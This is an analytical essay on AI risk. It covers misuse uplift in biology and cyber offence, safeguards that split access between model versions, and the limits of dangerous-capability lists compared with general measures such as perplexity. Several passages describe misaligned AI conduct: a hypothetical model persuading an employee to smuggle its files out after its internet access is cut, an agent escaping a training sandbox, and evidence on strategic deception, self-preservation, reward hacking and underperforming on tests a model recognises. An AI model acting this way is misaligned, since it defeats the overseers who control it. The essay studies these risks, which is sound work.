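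These decisions are reasonable even though the laboratory trial found no significant effect. By the time a company has a clear positive result, the model could have been available for months, and leaving out a needed safeguard would do far more harm than adding an unnecessary one. Because companies have good reason to add safeguards before the evidence is clear, the safeguards are poor evidence that the models give much uplift.

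### Whether a dangerous skill can be separated from general ability

The misuse argument applies even to a system that is capable in only one domain. But nearly all the models in these studies had broad abilities, and developers would like to remove the dangerous skills while keeping the rest. They can try to keep a dangerous skill out of the model or prevent people from using that skill.

The first approach is to remove material about the skill from the model's training data. This is difficult for cyber offence, because much of hacking is ordinary programming and patiently testing how a system behaves when misused. A model that learns to find and repair faults has learned much of what it needs to exploit them. Removal might work better in parts of biology that depend on facts a model must have read because it can't work them out by reasoning.

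Some developers also release their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can then train the model further, and might restore some of what the developer took out.

Anthropic instead controls access to a single underlying model, which it offers as Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations with beneficial projects in those fields can apply to use Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that a less capable model answers when Fable 5's safeguards detect a sensitive topic. Anthropic deliberately set the safeguards to trigger too often, and they did so in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

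This separates users, but the dangerous skill remains in the model. Even the line between topics is hard to draw:

- Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a general programming benchmark. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, attributes the gap to cyber safeguards that reacted to tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.
- In August 2026, Anthropic reduced Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% because they stopped too much harmless work, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Virology and toxicology remained off limits, although both have plenty of legitimate uses.

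Biological skill also seems to rise as models improve at other tasks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model improved on Opus 5 mainly in coding, computer use, mathematics, science and long professional tasks. Its results on biological and chemical risks differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic gave it the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Anthropic may also have trained the model on biology directly.

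Transformer predicted that the first society-scale AI risks would come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else. But the models that have worried developers most are good at nearly everything. Although a misuse argument need not assume that a system is generally capable, a company that tries to build a better general assistant will probably also improve the assistant's dangerous skills.

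### Tacit knowledge, materials and defence

Many biologists doubt that written advice would give attackers what they lack. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skills people learn through repetition, such as recognising an unhealthy culture by sight. Supporters of this objection can point to the Active Site trial, in which both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

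Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, offer another explanation for the trial's result. They and a colleague examined one task in which participants had to choose materials and a method on a computer before starting the laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, but only 12 finished the task, which suggested that a lack of hands-on skill stopped most of the others. Rodriguez and colleagues found from the participants' notebooks that only 29 had used the right materials and method in their final attempt, so the success rate at the practical stage could have been as high as 41%, instead of 21%.

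The models had often given wrong advice, and models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a new trial might find more uplift. But 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, which means lack of practical skill was also an obstacle.

Jia, Bostock, Mak and several colleagues (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. They work for SecureBio, an organisation that aims to prevent biological attacks, and draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. The objection is in any case much weaker for experts, who already have the practical skill, and barely applies to cyberattacks.

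Attackers also need materials, equipment and somewhere to work. The Active Site trial gave both groups a fully equipped laboratory, so a real novice would be less likely to succeed than the participants were. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and in Anthropic's tests Mythos Preview could not reliably design orders that would both work and escape screening. Controls on materials may therefore keep working after advice becomes easy to get. They have no close equivalent in cyber offence, where an attacker needs only a computer and an internet connection.

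The remaining objection is that AI also helps defenders. AI Impacts lists it as a reply to the argument from faster discovery, since AI that does more intellectual work should also speed up risk reduction. Defenders outnumber attackers, have more money and can work openly. Access controls can add to this advantage. For example, Anthropic first offered Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

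How much AI helps defenders depends on how quickly they can use what it gives them. A software company can fix a flaw within days, though many customers install the fix late. A vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it, and AI shortens only some of those stages. Defenders also have to maintain protection everywhere, because an attacker needs only one gap.

Companies don't always maintain their safeguards. From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons were off for its contractors' traffic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also thought that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt would have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights, but it did not think that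 states were making this a priority.

The premise about defences is the hardest to judge, and whether it holds probably depends on the domain. In cyber offence, AI helps attackers a lot, but defenders can respond quickly. In biology, the measured help for novices has been small so far, but a successful attack would be much harder to contain.

### How much harm misuse could do

Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts gave anonymous estimates over three rounds and could revise them after reading each other's reasons. On average, they gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even if people adopted practical safeguards.

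In the survey, a catastrophe meant, for example, over a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses, so a severe cyberattack could qualify through its financial losses while killing very few people. The experts gave all 24 risks a more than 5% chance of catastrophe, so they may have been a pessimistic group or have interpreted the threshold loosely. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, and they are not measured frequencies.

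A million deaths would be an immense tragedy, but extinction would require killing roughly 8,000 times as many people. An attack would have to reach isolated communities and defeat every attempt by survivors to protect themselves. Far fewer people want to kill everyone than want to hurt a particular enemy, since killing everyone would include themselves and everyone they cared about. AI Impacts' argument for existential risk depends on assuming that some technology could threaten all of humanity and that AI would bring it within someone's reach. Showing that AI helps people with known weapons does not establish either assumption.

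To disempower people permanently, an attacker would need the resources, cooperation and protection that any takeover requires, as well as the ability to cause destruction. Karnofsky warned in 2016, in a passage AI Impacts quotes, that powerful technology in the hands of authoritarians could have permanent effects on the world. That is possible, but an AI would need far more than skill in a single domain to help them take and keep power.

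## Whether lists of dangerous capabilities miss risks that come from generality

A capability profile covers only the dangers that someone has thought of, so a system could pass every test on the list and still be dangerous. How much this matters depends on what people use the list for. An argument that certain abilities are enough to make a system dangerous doesn't need a complete list, because an unlisted danger would only add to the risk. The restated arguments about takeover and misuse therefore still hold if the list has gaps. But a company that releases a model because it passed the tests is relying on the list having no important gaps.

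### Four ways a list can fail

The simplest way for a list to fail is by omitting an ability. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) contrasts chess programs with GPT-4. Nobody can predict a top chess program's moves, but it will never do anything except play chess. While learning to predict text, GPT-4 picked up many abilities that its developers neither intended nor expected. Testers are likely to overlook more abilities in a model that has more of them. Lists of propensities can also be incomplete. OpenAI had not specifically tested for flattery or the endorsement of harmful ideas before it released a GPT-4o update that did both, which it withdrew in April 2025.

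Abilities can also be harmless separately and dangerous together. Suppose a model can write a malicious software update for a hospital but can't install it, because an engineer has to approve every update. The model can also write a convincing message from the engineer's manager, which would achieve little by itself. With both abilities, it could get the update installed. To find this plan without human help, the model needs a world model that links software to how hospital staff behave. Testers could test some combinations of abilities, but there are too many to cover. The nine abilities that Shevlane and colleagues listed in 2023 form 502 combinations of two or more, including 36 pairs.

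A system that can learn can gain new capabilities after its developer has tested it. Aguirre notes that general-purpose systems can learn new tasks while they operate. Suppose an assistant with a lasting memory knows nothing about power-station software when it is tested, then spends six months at an electricity company reading manuals and fault reports. Even if the list of dangerous capabilities was complete and the test was accurate, the result is now out of date. Changes to the software around a model can have a similar effect. GPT-6 Astra did much better on unfamiliar games when that software preserved its earlier reasoning, so a customer who gives a model a better memory may be using a more capable system than the one its developer tested.

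Finally, a system might find a new route when people block the expected one. A navigation program can avoid a closed road, but it can't talk a guard into opening the barrier, because its model contains only roads. A broader system has more alternatives, and a connected world model helps it see them. If its developer cut off its internet access to stop it copying itself, it might persuade an employee to carry its files out. Real models already look for workarounds, as they did in the office-computing tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues. But those workarounds were all within computing, so they are weak evidence that a model would switch to a completely different domain.

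### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Aguirre judges danger by three broad properties instead of a list of abilities: high autonomy (acting independently), high generality (broad scope and adaptability) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A system with only one or two of these can be fairly easy to manage. A self-driving car is autonomous but has a narrow scope, and a chatbot can be general but leave every action to its user. The danger is greatest when a system has all three. As of March 2025, Aguirre thought only humans had that combination. He would make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that have all three, and protect developers of more limited systems from that liability.

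This approach can cover abilities that nobody has listed, and combinations that nobody has tried, because it doesn't require anyone to foresee the particular harm. But it has no clear threshold for "high". When Aguirre was writing, AI systems still lagged in autonomy. Models such as Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a week, so several companies' best models are arguably in the danger zone or close to it. Knowing this doesn't help anyone decide which of them needs stronger safeguards against hacking. The zone also leaves out some dangerous systems. A chatbot with no autonomy can help someone make a weapon, and a military cyber agent with little generality can cause a catastrophe. Aguirre's policy proposals include a limit that is easier to measure, a hard cap on the computing power that companies use to train and run AI.

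The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, combines generality with a list of criteria. It defines a general-purpose AI model partly by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Stricter rules apply to models that pose systemic risk, and the Act presumes that a model does if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can add other models based on criteria that include autonomy and how well a model learns new tasks.

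The Code of Practice, which companies can follow to comply with the Act, then lists four systemic risks to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It also has companies look for other systemic risks. A model's generality therefore helps determine whether it needs close examination, and the list sets the minimum that the examination covers. The open-ended search is a sensible way to address unlisted dangers, but companies have a commercial reason not to search too thoroughly.

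### What tests of separate properties can show

Loss of control is hard to test for because no single ability produces it. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to it. They considered three kinds of validity:

- **Construct validity** is whether a test really measures the property.
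- **Content validity** is whether it covers the whole property.
- **External validity** is whether the result would hold outside the experiment.

Three authors independently scored each study on three kinds of validity and settled differences by majority vote. They classed evidence as "speculative" if the study was inadequate on any of the three, and otherwise as weak or strong evidence for or against the property. Overall, they judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability. The table shows how the verdicts would change with stricter or more generous scoring.

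| Property | Strict | Actual | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Agency | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Persuasion, reward hacking, self-preservation, pursuing the wrong goal outside training | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
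| Situational awareness | Highly implausible | Weakly implausible | Weakly plausible |

No study scored well on external validity. Uuk and colleagues think this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous properties, because researchers can't responsibly create a fully realistic test. The evidence on agency shows models working independently on technical tasks, mainly programming, but it doesn't show that this independence carries over to very different fields such as social manipulation.

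The studies cover models released up to mid-2025, and their conclusion about situational awareness is out of date. Models now recognise tests more often, as the simulated exercises after the UK AISI incident showed. This affects other properties too, since a model may need to recognise a test before it can deliberately underperform on it.

Uuk and colleagues assessed eight properties separately and acknowledge that they do not model how the properties combine. They call the properties necessary contributors, but nobody knows whether having all eight would be sufficient. The chance that one system has all eight also depends heavily on how the properties are related. Suppose each has a 50% chance of being present in some future system. If they are independent, the chance of all eight is about 0.4%, but if they always occur together, it is 50%. Generality makes them more likely to occur together,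 because training that improves a broad model may strengthen many abilities at once. A test of one component, such as self-copying or resistance to shutdown, can give an early warning, but it can't show that a system could escape human control.

The survey of 272 experts by Saeri and colleagues partly avoids this problem by making "dangerous capabilities" a single item that includes deception, persuasion, cyber offence, political strategy and self-copying. The item tied for the highest expected severity of the 24 risks. Experts gave it a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments continued as before, and 12% if they adopted practical safeguards. Experts could take combinations of these capabilities into account, but we can't tell from their answers which combinations they had in mind.

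The survey still worked from a list of 24 categories, drawn from a review of 74 existing frameworks, so it could easily have left out a danger that no framework mentioned. Saeri and colleagues also did not ask how likely it was that at least one of the risks would lead to catastrophe. Experts gave each risk at least a 5% chance of doing so, even with safeguards. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71% or more. If they all led to catastrophe in the same circumstances, it could be as low as 12%, the figure for the most likely risks.

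### The dispute over perplexity

A general measure of capability might provide warning of abilities that nobody has listed. Pachocki argues that AI's abilities come mostly from training a model to predict a very large body of data, and that developers' other methods mainly make use of the result. If so, a model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, should reveal a general advance before anyone knows what the model can do with it. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting more transformative capabilities once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He says he does not know what they will be, and that "we may not be testing for them today".

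At that level, the model's average probability for the correct token would be about 50%, compared with 47% for the OpenAI model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. That increase would take only about five months at the pace Cotra and Denain measured for 2026.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the shared measure, calling it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". They want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. OpenAI says its competitive position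 suffered in September, when it paused work on its most capable models after an agent escaped a training sandbox. The proposal doesn't set the first limit or specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own record and called pretraining loss, which is another name for log-perplexity, an excellent research tool. But he found three drawbacks in using it as a limit, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes:

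- **It misses later training.** Loss ignores what models gain from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149 on Anthropic's index of overall capability, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.
- **It is easy to game.** A developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost.
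- **It could push companies towards reinforcement learning.** Kaplan thinks this stage of training carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Lorica adds a related problem from Kaplan's reply: companies could use a pause in pretraining to find better methods, and would then advance quickly once the limit was lifted.

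Companies' models are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000 each. If one divides the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,600, their average losses are 0.80 and 0.625, and a limit of 0.70 would stop only the second model. Companies could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, provided they all used the same text.

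Deliberate gaming of a perplexity limit would be harder to prevent. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe that a company could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z". It would be very bad at predicting ordinary text containing that letter, so its perplexity would be misleadingly high. They still think a limit would do some good, because it uses a specific number and is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

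These are strong objections to relying on pretraining loss alone, but not to every general measure. Kaplan's first objection itself relies on one, an index of overall capability, to show what loss leaves out. He proposes tracking overall capability after training, along with models' ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki had also said that limits should use "perplexity and other measurements". Both favour a mixture of measures and disagree mainly about how much weight to give perplexity. However, because an index of overall capability combines the results of many tests, it can detect an untested ability only if that ability improves along with the tested ones.

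### What lists are good for

A developer can't tell from a loss of 0.70 what to do next. Pachocki acknowledges this, and Larsen and colleagues summarise the problem as "detachment from actionable evaluations". Developers can tie a specific threshold to a specific response. OpenAI, for example, used its Critical threshold for cyber offence to determine which safeguards Astra needed. The company would not have known from a rise in general ability whether to worry about hacking or pathogens.

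People can also extend a list. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its release process. This works well for most new problems, but someone has to notice the problem first, and the harm must be reversible. It would not help on a first critical try, when a failure could not be undone. For such dangers, a list has to be nearly complete in advance, or developers need some other reason to be cautious.

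A general measure can provide that reason, but it doesn't help equally with every gap in a list.

| Gap in the list | What a general measure adds | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted ability | A reason to search more widely | Open-ended testing |
| Dangerous combination | A weak warning, if abilities improve together | Tests that require several abilities at once |
| Ability learned after testing | Nothing from pretraining loss, which stays the same | Repeated tests, and limits on what the system can remember |
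| New route around a safeguard | Very little | Monitoring the system's actions and limiting its access |

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how companies divide their computing power. These are useful measures that neither list dangers nor score general ability. Measuring oversight is especially relevant to systems that learn after testing or find new methods, because it concerns what people could catch while a system is in use.

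A general measure is probably most useful as a trigger for wider testing, while the list determines which safeguards to apply. Even a fairly inaccurate measure would be worth having for this purpose, because a false alarm leads only to some extra tests. Mistakes would be much more serious if the measure were a binding limit, since it could stop a harmless model or let a dangerous one through.
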